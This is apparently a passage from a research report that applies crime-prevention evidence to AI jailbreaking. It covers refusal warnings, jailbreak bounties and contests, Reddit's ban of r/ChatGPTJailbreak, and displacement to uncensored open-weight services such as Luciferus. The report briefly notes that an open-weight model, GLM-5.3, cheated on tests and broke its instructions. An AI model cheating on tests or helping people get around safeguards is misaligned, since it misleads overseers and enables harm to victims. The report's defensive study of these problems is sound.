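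Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, using a fake site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The trial involved 528 men. Among those who saw no warning, 60 percent tried to enter the site, compared with 43 percent of those who read that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, and 38 percent of those who also saw an animation of a man being arrested. The five-point difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024) reports a third trial, with 474 men, in which offers of confidential help put off about as many people as legal threats did.

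Google displays a warning when someone appears to be searching for sexual images of children. In February 2025, it replaced a message that mainly explained how to report such images with one about the consequences of looking for them and where to get help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared 696,653 search sessions in nine countries that received the new message with 371,673 sessions in five countries that had no warning, before and after the change. Relative to the trend in the five countries without a warning, the new message reduced repeat searches for such images within the same session by 3.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0). Only 0.73 percent of sessions included a click on a link to a help service.

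This estimate, from a team that includes Google employees, measures the effect of replacing an older warning with a better one, so showing a warning rather than none may help more. But Umbach and colleagues could see only what people did on Google during one session, and some may have continued elsewhere or returned the next day. The IWF, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet, reports that 82 percent of people who were shown a warning and a chatbot on Pornhub didn't appear to search for the images again in that session. Some of them would presumably have stopped anyway, since the site had blocked the search.

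Ó Ciardha and colleagues compared warning messages on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, where special software hides visitors' identities. Over 70 days in late 2025, people who made a blocked search saw one of nine messages. On the seven days when Ahmia chose the message at random, 12 percent of people who saw a neutral description of a self-help programme clicked on a link to help. A message saying that such searches add to the harm to children raised the odds of a click by 76 percent, which works out to about 20 percent of people clicking.

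None of the messages measurably changed how many searches Ahmia had to block. The start of the campaign brought no clear change either, although the confidence interval runs from a 25 percent fall in the odds to a 13 percent rise. Ahmia had already blocked these searches and shown a warning for years, so people easily deterred by a message may have left before the study began.

### Police adverts about paid attacks

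From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts aimed at people searching for "booters", services that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a website or a gamer's connection with traffic until it stops working. Like a wrapper around a jailbroken model, a booter lets people buy a result they don't know how to produce. The adverts told young people that such attacks are illegal.

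*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured the attacks themselves, using decoy machines that booters unknowingly relied on to send traffic. Attacks rose in both Britain and the United States during 2017, with trend-line slopes of 3.2 and 5.3 respectively on the researchers' scale. While the adverts ran, the American slope steepened to 6.8 and the British one was almost flat, at -0.1. British attacks stayed level until August, when they jumped and then began to grow again.

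The comparison covers only one campaign, and two other events around that time could also have affected attacks. A British court sentenced a man over a booter called vDOS on 19 December 2017, days before the adverts started, and police shut another booter in April. Collier and colleagues estimate that the sentence reduced attacks on Britain for only three weeks and that the closure had no significant effect there, so neither is likely to explain six months without growth. The comparison remains the best evidence that an online message reduced an offence, rather than searches or clicks.

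Moneva and colleagues tested four adverts on people in the Netherlands who searched for similar services in early 2021. People clicked on the advert saying that attacks ruin games for everyone 9.3 percent of the times it appeared at the top of the results, compared with 7.6 percent for one saying that attacks are illegal, 7.0 percent for one offering information, and 5.4 percent for one suggesting that people win fairly by practising. Clicks are a poor measure of prevention because someone who reads that attacks are illegal and closes the browser has done what the police wanted but counts as a failure. About 85 percent of those who clicked left the linked page immediately.

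### What a refusal could say

Like these warnings, a model's refusal appears just after someone has asked for something forbidden. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a paper on how AI might help writers by refusing them, reports that people's reactions to a refusal vary with its tone and content. Nobody seems to have tested refusal wording on people trying to jailbreak a model, so the comparison below is an untested proposal based on theory and on other offences.

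| Refusal | Closest evidence | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Interrupting people may deter some of them by itself | Honest users don't know what to do next |
| Notice that use is monitored | A warning about arrest worked in a small trial; notices to intruders had no reliable effect | Users learn to ignore it if nothing follows |
| Statement of harm | Most clicks on help links on Ahmia, but no fall in searches | Offends people with innocent requests |
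| Offer of a safe alternative | Offers of help worked about as well as legal threats in one trial | Some people want only the forbidden output |

A notice about monitoring should be more credible from an AI provider than on the dark web, because the provider can usually connect a request to an account, but the notice still has to be true. After closing a booter in 2024, the National Crime Agency told the service's users, "We are watching you. Is it worth it?" They had reason to believe it because they had just heard that police had arrested a suspect. A forum member who still has an account after ignoring the same notice forty times has learned that it means little, and an explorer may even take it as a challenge. A provider would therefore do better to save such notices for accounts it is prepared to suspend.

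A warning that describes harm makes more sense when the request has an obvious victim. A man who asks for a fake nude picture of his colleague may have told himself that it's only a joke, and a sentence about how such pictures hurt people makes that excuse harder to believe. A similar warning would be absurd as a reply to someone writing a gory scene for a novel.

The model could offer to write a less graphic version for the novelist. The message to an explorer could instead link to a programme that pays people who report bypasses. The messages should not identify the word or phrase that set off the filter, since that would show an attacker what to change.

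Regular members of a jailbreak-sharing community have seen hundreds of refusals and know that they are breaking the rules. A better warning message is therefore most likely to work at the start of the crime script, before someone looks for a forum.

A provider could test warning messages without extra danger, since the model would refuse the request whatever the wording. It could randomly assign accounts to different messages, then count how many tried again for the same output within a week and how many got it. If 20 percent normally try again, about 6,000 accounts for each of two messages would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 18 percent. A large provider could probably find that many accounts in a few days. The provider wouldn't see people who switched to another company's model.

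### Bounties and public contests

A bug bounty pays people for privately reporting a weakness to whoever can fix it. Software companies have run them for decades, and AI companies now pay for reports of jailbreaks as well. With a bounty, someone who finds a bypass may be paid for reporting it, rather than getting only an audience by posting it.

The leading companies select who takes part in their most sensitive programmes. Anthropic invited people to the HackerOne bounty that offered up to $15,000. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. It chose participants from applicants and made them sign an agreement not to disclose their prompts, the model's answers or their findings.

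Public contests are open to far more people. In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack a demonstration version of its filters for a week. It paid a total of $55,000 to four of the 339 participants, an average of $162 across all participants. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a website called the Arena where people compete for prizes by attacking models. In one 2025 contest there, participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models working as agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

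HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, asked players to get past increasingly difficult defences and make a model ignore its instructions and produce a set phrase. This isn't quite jailbreaking, since the phrase was harmless, but many of the same tricks work for both. Learn Prompting (2023), which organised the contest, reports that people worldwide submitted more than 600,000 prompts for a share of over $35,000. In *Announcing HackAPrompt 1.0*, Schulhoff puts the prizes for a planned later contest at $500,000, but the figure is $100,000 in another version of the announcement.

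OpenAI's confidentiality agreement kept the methods from people who might copy them, but it also stopped participants from showing off what they had done and outsiders from learning how weak the safeguards were. HackAPrompt's organisers instead published the submissions, without names, as a research dataset that anyone could read.

Software researchers often compromise by giving a company a fixed time, commonly 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. Under this arrangement, an explorer would get both a reward and an audience. The arrangement is riskier for jailbreaks because a provider may block the exact prompt while the idea behind it still works, as Timm and colleagues found with public methods. Publishing the details after 90 days could then help people make new variants.

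An explorer can also claim credit for a bypass without revealing the method. In July 2026 Pliny announced a universal jailbreak but withheld the method for disclosure. Such an announcement still counts as a win in the race to break a model, and the only useful thing copiers learn is that a bypass exists. But followers have to take the claim on trust, which may push the explorer to publish some proof.

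### Whether they divert people or train them

Supporters hope that bounties and contests will draw people away from posting bypasses in public. Some explorers seem open to this, since several people Inie and colleagues interviewed wanted developers to fix the weaknesses they found. But a person can do paid work and still post bypasses in public, as Pliny did in 2024.

A bounty could also encourage people to delay reporting bypasses. Someone who expects a company to announce a $25,000 prize next month has a reason to keep a bypass secret until then, while other people may be using the same weakness. A permanent programme that pays for bypasses whenever people report them would avoid this, though it might attract many weak reports.

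The opposite worry is that contests teach people to attack models and introduce them to others who do it. HackAPrompt was meant to suit beginners, including people without technical skills, according to its page on AIcrowd, the platform that hosted it. The page also directed questions to a Discord server. More than 2,800 people took part, and the organisers sorted their methods into 29 techniques. Many players must have improved at this kind of attack, but there is no evidence of how many later misused a model or would have learned the same things on Reddit.

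In the Tensor Trust game, seeing an attack succeed led few newcomers to become attackers. If contests work the same way, publishing the winning methods would mostly help people who already look for bypasses rather than recruit new ones. But these players had already joined a game about attacking models, so the result may not apply to outsiders drawn in by a large prize.

A contest could stop most active publishers from posting bypasses and still increase the total number of people who publish them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 25 active publishers enter and 20 of them stop posting in public. If the contest also attracts 2,800 beginners and 1 percent of them start to publish, there are 28 new publishers and 33 in total, although the beginners' methods would probably be worse on average. With an invitation-only bounty, the same 20 might stop and almost nobody would start. A count of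 contest entries or reported flaws therefore can't establish whether a contest reduces the number of people who publish bypasses.

A provider with more suitable applicants than places could measure the effect of its reward program by choosing among them by lottery, then comparing how often those accepted and those turned away posted working bypasses in public over the next year. Applicants would have to give the names they use online. Some would post under other names, but both groups would have the same opportunity to do so. No company appears to have published a comparison like this, so diversion and recruitment both remain plausible effects of unknown size.

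An invitation-only bounty that credits participants publicly but delays publishing the details looks safer than an open contest that publishes every entry, if the provider mainly wants fewer methods in circulation. Open contests seem more likely to improve safeguards, because they collect attacks from many more people. Neither offers anything to people who only copy methods, since they have nothing to report.

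## Closing the forums where methods are shared

People who only copy methods need a place to find them. Closing a forum removes one such place, which makes it harder to find a community and copy a method, two early steps of the crime script. It also breaks up the audience that rewards explorers for posting. But only the company that hosts the forum can close it, and that is rarely the company whose model people are misusing.

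### A host's decision

News reports often confuse OpenAI's actions with Reddit's because both companies issue "bans". An OpenAI account ban stops someone from using ChatGPT under that name but doesn't remove their Reddit posts. When Reddit bans a forum, the posts are removed, but readers keep their ChatGPT accounts. A host can also close a forum without banning its members, as Reddit did in June 2020 when it closed thousands of forums with hateful content (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026, *Can hate speech be banned online?*).

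The distinction is harder to see on X, which hosts people's posts and also offers them Grok. In December 2025 the technology site PiunikaWeb reported that X's new terms, due to take effect on 15 January, would prohibit jailbreaking and let X close the accounts of people who did it. When applied to Grok users, this is a provider's account rule. The same article covered Reddit's ban on r/ChatGPTJailbreak that day, said the two looked like a coordinated effort, and ended with a message from "AI companies". It gave no evidence of coordination, and Reddit was acting as a forum host.

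A provider can still ask a host to act against a forum, or it can go to court, as Microsoft did to seize a website that Storm-2139 depended on. Otherwise it has to wait for the host to decide that the forum breaks the host's rules.

### The ban on r/ChatGPTJailbreak

The forum had more than 229,000 members when Reddit banned it, about 17 times as many as when Shen and colleagues collected their data in 2023. Reddit posted a notice that the forum had violated Rule 8, which usually covers interfering with the normal use of Reddit, according to PiunikaWeb. Users said they had received no warning.

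It isn't obvious how sharing ways around ChatGPT's safeguards interferes with Reddit. Some users speculated that the ban was related to Reddit's agreements to share data with companies such as OpenAI, but no public evidence supports this.

A journalist's enquiry may have contributed to Reddit's closure of one such forum. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) summarises a WIRED investigation into a Reddit thread where people exchanged ways to make Google's Gemini undress women in photographs. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked for a version in a bikini, and another user supplied it. Reddit removed the request and the fake picture after WIRED alerted it. A spokesperson cited the site's rule against intimate images made without consent and said Reddit had also banned the forum that hosted the thread. Mwende doesn't name the forum,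 but the subject and timing suggest r/ChatGPTJailbreak. It is unclear whether Reddit banned it before or after hearing from WIRED.

According to PiunikaWeb, displaced members were filling Discord servers, and some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company can close. The article appeared within hours of the ban, so it covers only the first reactions. Nobody seems to have published data on how many members regrouped, how many methods they shared afterwards, or whether misuse of any model fell. The membership figure of 229,000 is also a poor baseline, because people can join a forum and never return.

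Some of the misuse didn't depend on the forum's methods. In a few tests, WIRED found that basic requests in plain English could still turn pictures of clothed women into bikini deepfakes.

Reddit had already closed one large community devoted to misusing AI. In early 2018 it banned r/deepfakes, where people shared pornographic videos that software had altered to show celebrities' faces. The forum had more than 91,000 subscribers, according to The Week's *Deepfakes*. Twitter, Pornhub and the image host Gfycat had announced their own bans before Reddit did. Some members had thought the forum was safe because it only linked to videos on other sites. Vice reported that others were already setting up new places to post videos and share tips. People were still making and requesting fake sexual images on 4chan in 2025, so the ban didn't end the practice, though it may have slowed its growth.

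### What happened after other bans

The best measurements of a closure's effects come from hate and harassment forums. The studies measured different outcomes, so the table separates changes in a community's size from changes in its members' behavior.

| Community | Size | Conduct | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate, banned June 2015 | 21.2% of regular posters stopped using Reddit, against 10.5% of similar users | Excess use of hate words fell 91% | To the end of 2015 |
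| r/CoonTown, banned August 2015 | 19.3% stopped, against 15.7% | Excess use of hate words fell 81% | To the end of 2015 |
| The_Donald, moved to its own site February 2020 | People posting fell from 80,002 to 38,510 | More hostile | 120 days before and after |
| Incels, moved to its own site November 2017 | People posting fell from 18,088 to 2,270 | Little clear change | 120 days before and after |
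| Kiwi Farms, disrupted late 2022 | Users, posts and traffic fell by about half | Objectionable content stayed online | Outages for several weeks, then back online |

The first two rows come from *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017). r/fatpeoplehate mocked overweight people and r/CoonTown was racist. The researchers matched each person who had posted at least five times in either forum with someone who used similar forums and whose account had a similar age, score and number of posts. They then compared how the two groups changed after the ban.

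The difference in departures implies that the ban drove about 2,400 of r/fatpeoplehate's 22,211 regular posters off Reddit, and about 120 of r/CoonTown's 3,347. Most regular posters stayed and posted about as much as one would have expected without the ban, but they used far fewer hateful words. In the table, "excess use" is how much more often they used such words than the matched users did.

Part of this fall was almost automatic, because the figures from before the ban include posts in the banned forums, which were devoted to such language. The size of the fall also depends on the word list. With a longer list compiled by software, r/CoonTown's excess fell by 59 percent instead of 81. But Chandrasekharan and colleagues found no significant change in hate speech in the forums that former members moved into, and the copycat forums that former members set up either went quiet within weeks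 or were closed by Reddit.

This is good evidence that the ban worked for Reddit. Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that the ban may have moved the behaviour to other websites, which matters more for jailbreaks than for insults. Removing insults from Reddit protects its users even if the insults continue elsewhere, but a jailbreak does its harm when somebody uses it on a model, so removing every jailbreak from Reddit would do little good if the same people were copying them from Discord.

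In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied two communities that had moved to their own websites. The_Donald supported Donald Trump, and Incels was for men who blamed women or their own looks for their lack of a partner. The researchers compared more than six million posts from before and after the moves. They looked for sudden changes at the date of each move and traced individuals who had kept the same username.

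"Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation? Evidence from r/The_Donald and r/Incels" concludes that posts, active users and newcomers all fell significantly after the two communities moved from Reddit to their own sites. But comparing the last 120 days on Reddit with the first 120 days away, the total number of posts and comments fell by only 10 percent for The_Donald, from about 2.95 million to 2.67 million, and rose by 15 percent for Incels, from about 358,000 to 411,000. The conclusion and the totals can both be right if posting dropped sharply at the time of the move and then recovered as the new sites grew.

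The average person posting on the Incels site wrote 181 posts, compared with 20 on Reddit. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the higher averages mainly to which users moved. The users they could trace had been more active than others before the move and became less active after it.

If a jailbreak-sharing community behaved like this, most of the casual readers would leave after a ban, but many of the explorers would stay. New methods might appear almost as often, but fewer people would see them. That could still prevent a good deal of misuse, because copiers account for most of the use of a shared method. The fall in newcomers is therefore the most encouraging result, although the study counted only newcomers who posted, and people can copy a jailbreak without posting.

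Members of The_Donald became more hostile towards their opponents and wrote more in terms of "we" and "they". Closing a jailbreak forum might also make its community worse, if hobbyists left and a higher proportion of the remaining members wanted to do harm. This is speculation, since political hostility is very different from an interest in bypassing safeguards, and the Incels community showed no such change.

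Communities also differ in how well they survive a move. Earlier work reviewed in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) found that followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, whose forum Reddit banned in 2018, were better than r/fatpeoplehate's members at rebuilding their old connections on Voat, a site that resembled Reddit. Many people who moved to Voat kept their usernames, as *The Big Ban Theory* (2026) notes, which would have made it easier to find old friends. The QAnon ban coincided with Voat's busiest day for new accounts since 2015, according to *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025). But Voat was far smaller than Reddit, where six large general forums had 158 times as much activity as their counterparts on Voat.

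Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats, found that people discover jailbreaking methods on 4chan, develop them together on Discord, advertise them on X and sell them on Telegram, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. Reddit's members could therefore move to communities that already existed, but a newcomer searching the web may have more trouble finding a Discord server than a public forum.

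Kiwi Farms was harder to close because it ran its own website. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu and Hutchings, 2023) examines how several companies tried for months to keep this long-running harassment forum offline, in what was probably the technology industry's largest effort against a single forum. After several weeks of outages, the campaigners lost interest and the forum's users quickly returned. The campaign halved the forum's activity, which is a substantial effect, but it had aimed to shut the forum down. Vu and Hutchings conclude that acting against one supplier after another is unlikely to work very well unless somebody also stops the people who maintain the site, for instance by arresting them.

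Police could seldom make arrests over a jailbreak forum, since most of what happens there is legal. Even when police can close a service, the benefit may be small, as Collier and colleagues found in Britain after police shut a booter in 2018.

A forum on Reddit is much easier to close than one with its own website, because Reddit controls everything the forum needs to run. But closing it may push the members onto a site that is harder to close. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore suggest that hosts act before a community is large enough to move, which would mean Reddit acted late if the same applies to jailbreaks.

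### Quarantine and other lighter measures

A host can also limit a forum without closing it. Reddit's quarantine, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe it, removes a forum from the site's search results and front page, and shows a warning to anyone who follows a direct link. In restricted mode, people can still read the forum but most can't post. A ban makes the forum inaccessible and removes everything in it.

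Quarantine should mainly reduce the number of newcomers, because regular members already know the address and can click past the warning. The_Donald had been in quarantine for more than four months when Horta Ribeiro and colleagues began counting, yet 80,002 people posted there over the next 120 days. The quarantine may have reduced the number of people posting, but the community was still very active.

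For jailbreaks, keeping newcomers from joining a forum might be enough to reduce misuse. Someone whose request an AI has just refused for the first time is more likely to search for help than to know the name of a forum. But hiding a forum on Reddit does little if a search engine still lists it, so the host and the search engine may both have to act.

A quarantine also warns members that a ban may follow. The warning is meant to give them a chance to change their behaviour, but they can use the time to leave instead. After Reddit quarantined The_Donald, its moderators created a backup website and advertised it at the top of the forum for months, so members had another place to post when Reddit stopped most of them from posting on the forum. r/ChatGPTJailbreak reportedly had no such notice, which was harder on its honest members but gave everybody less time to organise.

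Restricted mode could suit jailbreaks better than hate speech. Old insults remain offensive, but by late 2024 jailbreaks shared on cybercrime forums usually stopped working within about a week. If nobody could post replacements, a forum would soon be of little use to someone who wanted a prompt to copy, though researchers could still read it. Its general advice would stay useful for longer, since old ideas can work in new wording. Members who wanted to share new methods would also still have a reason to move elsewhere.

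Removing individual posts does the least damage to other users. It makes sense for a fake nude picture, which has a victim and is usually easy to recognise. A method is harder to judge, because moderators may not know whether it works unless they test it. By the time they decide, members may have copied it elsewhere. In the case WIRED found, Reddit acted on the picture only after a journalist pointed it out.

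None of this evidence shows which measure most reduces misuse of AI models. If a forum's members are mainly harmless hobbyists, a host could start by quarantining the forum and removing posts that target real people. The host would have more reason to ban the forum immediately if its moderators encouraged such posts.

### Losing an early warning

Defenders can also use an open forum to learn what attackers are doing. Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, published a list of jailbreaking communities for others to follow, with Pliny's Discord server at the top. The research on filters has also depended on these forums, and providers can use the posts to find a weakness before many people exploit it.

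This loss could outweigh the benefit of closing a forum. Suppose a method on an open forum gains 50 new users a day and the provider blocks it after 7 days, so 350 people use it. After a ban, the members move to a private server, and the number of new users falls by half to 25 a day, as activity fell by half at Kiwi Farms. If the provider now takes 20 days to notice and block the method, 500 people use it. With these invented numbers, the ban reduces misuse only if the provider blocks the method in less than 14 days.

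The delay need not be that long. Whoever uses a private method still has to send it to the model, where the provider can see it. But the provider may not recognise it, because even a regularly retrained filter can miss most attacks of an unfamiliar kind. The provider can learn what to look for from a forum post. Losing these posts would probably hurt small companies and independent researchers more than large providers, which have their own staff and records.

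Defenders can also monitor the places users move to after a forum closes. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* describes analysts watching discussions of supposed jailbreaks on dark web forums and Telegram in June 2026, six months after Reddit's ban. They saw one user announce the release of Fable 5 the day after it came out. ZeroFox sells this kind of monitoring, so it has an interest in showing that it's possible, and its analysts can't report on the servers they failed to get into. Methods also spread more slowly on private servers, which partly makes up for defenders discovering them later.

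Quarantine has an advantage here, but only while the forum's members stay. A provider's staff can bookmark the hidden forum and keep reading it, while a casual user may never find it.

### Free expression and research

Most members of a jailbreak-sharing community have hurt nobody, and a ban silences them along with the few who have. They may be discussing how a model works, complaining about a silly refusal or warning that a safeguard is weak. People who object to such bans on free-expression grounds can fairly say that closing a forum of 229,000 people is a broad way to stop particular kinds of behaviour.

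One reply is that Reddit is a private company and may decide what to host. In *trust & safety*, a collection of articles on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick argues that only officials, or people acting at their behest, can censor protected expression, and that everyone else is exercising their own right to choose what to associate with. He was writing about American visa rules for people who work in content moderation, but the argument applies equally to a forum about jailbreaks. It supports Reddit's right to close the forum, at least in the United States, but closing it may still be unwise, and members may still have grounds for complaint when the reasons are unclear.

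When a host won't explain why it closed a forum, suspicions about its motives are hard to dispel, as a case from outside AI shows. Human Rights in China's *Reddit Bans Forum for Chinese Dissidents, Chinese Government Influence Suspected* reports that Reddit first banned the forum temporarily for lack of management. After several users volunteered to manage it, Reddit made the ban permanent and changed the reason to a violation of community rules. Reddit told members who appealed that the specific reason was confidential. A replacement forum lasted less than three hours. The suspicion of government influence remains unproven. The notice on r/ChatGPTJailbreak at least named a rule, though users had to guess how the forum had broken it.

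A clearer rule would prohibit posts that target a real person or give a working method for causing serious harm, and would allow general discussion of safeguards. Reddit could warn moderators who failed to enforce it, then ban the forum if they kept failing. This would address much of the objection about free expression, but the host would have to do more work, and people would still disagree about what counts as serious harm.

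When a host deletes a forum, it can also destroy much of the evidence needed to judge whether closing it worked. Shen and colleagues could measure how methods spread in 2023 because the posts were public. Chandrasekharan and colleagues point out that there is little evidence on moderation largely because researchers can no longer see removed content. Reddit could preserve this evidence by keeping a copy of each deleted forum for vetted researchers, with the usernames removed. Most of the prompts in it would already be too old to help anyone misuse a current model.

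## Displacement and how to measure a net reduction

People who lose a forum, an account or a working method may carry on somewhere else. Criminologists call it displacement when blocked offending moves to another place, time, target, method or offence. If a new filter prevents 400 cases of misuse on one model but causes 400 more on another, the provider has improved its own record without reducing the total.

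### Forms of displacement

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for American police, lists five forms of displacement. The last column of the table adapts them to AI, treating a provider's service as the place where misuse happens.

| Form | Ordinary example | Counterpart in AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | A burglar moves to the next neighbourhood | Using another provider's model, or an open-weight model at home |
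| Tactical | A burglar who can't get in at the back tries the front | Trying another bypass on the same model |
| Target | A burglar turns from homes to businesses | Choosing a victim whose photographs the filter doesn't recognise |
| Temporal | A thief waits until the patrol has gone | Waiting for somebody to post a new bypass |
| Offence | A burglar takes up robbery | Giving up on cloned voices and sending fake invoices |

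When a forum closes and its members regroup on a private server, they share methods in a new place, but the misuse may still involve the same model. Guerette also distinguishes displacement from replacement, in which a new offender takes over from one who has gone to prison or given up. If a wrapper closes and a rival takes its customers, the rival has replaced the operator.

Displacement is benign if it leaves less harm than before, as when a fraudster switches to a weaker model and writes less convincing messages. It is malign if it leaves more harm, as when someone moves from a hosted image generator to an open-weight model and then makes ten times as many fake nudes because nobody can ban him.

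The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, a fall in offending beyond the targets or places that a measure covered. Clarke and Weisburd proposed two reasons for it in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994). Offenders may not know how far the new risk extends, so they stay away from places where nothing has changed (deterrence). They may also overestimate how much harder or less rewarding the crime has become (discouragement). Similarly, a user whom one provider has banned might assume that other providers are watching too, or decide that getting around AI safeguards is no longer worth the trouble.

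### How often crime moves

The usual figures come from Guerette and Bowers (2009). *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* covers 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention that tested for displacement or diffusion. Many tested for more than one form, for a total of 572 examinations.

| Form | Examinations | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
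| Spatial | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26 percent is the share of examinations that found any sign of displacement, not the share of crime that moved. Only 13 of the studies had enough data to compare the amount of spatial displacement with the original reduction in crime. In these studies, displacement was smaller than the reduction on average, so crime still fell overall.

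Displacement and diffusion balance evenly only when the spatial results are included. For the other four forms together, 28 percent of examinations found displacement and 17 percent found diffusion. This matters for AI because trying another bypass on the same model is tactical displacement, one of these four forms.

Johnson and colleagues updated the work on situational measures in 2012 and again found diffusion about as likely as spatial displacement. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) found the same for police work concentrated on small areas. However, 3ie, an organisation that grades research reviews, has low confidence in the 2011 review.

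All these reviews probably miss some displacement. Most evaluators looked at neighbouring streets over a fairly short period, so they would not have noticed a burglar who moved to another city. Guerette adds that offenders may switch to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

### Whether the same rates apply to AI

Guerette's explanation of why blocked crime often doesn't move elsewhere partly applies to AI. Displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, what other crimes they know how to commit, and whether there are other opportunities nearby. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to cross town because the local supermarket has improved its security. Even among the burglars Bennett and Wright interviewed in 1984, only 43 percent said they would look for another target after being prevented from committing a burglary. Many AI users also give up easily. In Grosse and Ebert's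 survey, about half of those who had tried to get around a refusal had done so only once.

The main argument against using these rates concerns distance. Criminologists expect less displacement to places farther from the original one, because offenders know those places less well and have to travel to reach them. An AI user can switch to a rival's chatbot in minutes and learn from a forum which model's safeguards are currently easiest to get around. Familiarity with one chatbot is also far more useful for using another than a burglar's knowledge of one estate is for burgling another.

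There is some direct evidence of people moving between models. López G. found 4chan users making sexual images on their own computers after earlier contests to beat commercial filters, and Hughes and colleagues saw cybercriminals turn to open-weight models as jailbreaks became scarce. Neither study followed individuals as they switched. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, describes an attacker who abandoned a model that refused a request and took the same task to an uncensored version, which completed it. The case comes from records of prompts that Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected from attackers' computers.

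Most of the attackers in these records didn't need to switch, because simple false claims of permission got them what they wanted. The records come from people careless enough to leave them behind, and one case is too few to estimate how often attackers switch. But the records suggest that weak safeguards can make displacement look rare. If providers strengthened their safeguards, more people would have a reason to leave.

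The offline research is good evidence that displacement does not always cancel out prevention, but a poor basis for predicting how much displacement will occur with AI. Displacement is probably common among people who badly want a particular output and uncommon among people who only asked on a whim. A provider would have to measure how many people are in each group.

### Luciferus and the open-weight alternatives

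On 24 August 2026 the security firm Sophos found an advertisement on a hacking forum for Luciferus, a subscription chatbot that its seller offered as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the seller claimed to have built a model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos couldn't verify this and thought, with low confidence, that the service ran on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the researchers asked the cheapest version for a program to control someone else's computer remotely, it supplied code and an explanation in Russian. They didn't run the code, so they don't know whether it works.

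A service like this is attractive because no provider can patch a seller's own copy of an open-weight model, so it should keep working. Making jailbreaks expire sooner is one of the more promising measures against sharing them, but it does nothing against Luciferus and may even lead more people to buy it.

Luciferus's rivals include Nytheon AI, which combined several existing models in one service (SC Media, *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*), and MessiahGPT, which is aimed at criminals (Ticong, 2026, *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*). Someone with the right skills and hardware can download a model instead of using these sellers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards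 removed. In October the site took down a model that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks, but similar ones remained.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had already put the number of uncensored models at over 11,000, using software that checked connections between models as well as their labels. Some had more than a million downloads, and one had more than 19 million. One person or program can download a model many times, so these figures don't give the number of users. Many users want the models for nothing more harmful than erotic fiction. The study also found uncensored models inside hundreds of malicious applications.

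### What people lose by switching

How much capability someone loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on what they want to do. For fake sexual images the loss is probably small, since open-weight models had made most of the ones Cui and colleagues found on 4chan. For hacking, the loss was larger until recently. Mascellino reports that Trim built a hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models as late as June 2026, which suggests that the open-weight models of the time were not good enough.

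GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has since narrowed the gap. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and found that it could build complete software attacks by itself, an ability Anthropic had first announced in its own Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed on Claude models with safeguards.

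Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in this comparison, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.3 unusually capable at hacking for an open-weight model. The model may be less dependable than its best results suggest. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed multi-stage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular but broke its instructions in separate tests.

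It is less clear how much harm follows when people switch to such a model. In early autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. In October, a wave of serious software flaws came to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but is now "nervous about it". Lambert points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from Firefox users, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page.

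Switching can also cost money. A shared jailbreak is usually free, though the account it is used with may not be. Luciferus's forum advertisement listed prices of $35 to $75 a month, while its own website listed $22 to $47.14, and Sophos had no explanation for the difference. Suppose, as an invented example, that an output is worth $45 to someone. Paying $22 for it makes sense only if they think the service has at least a 49 percent chance of delivering. That would deter some casual users, but very few people who make a living from fraud.

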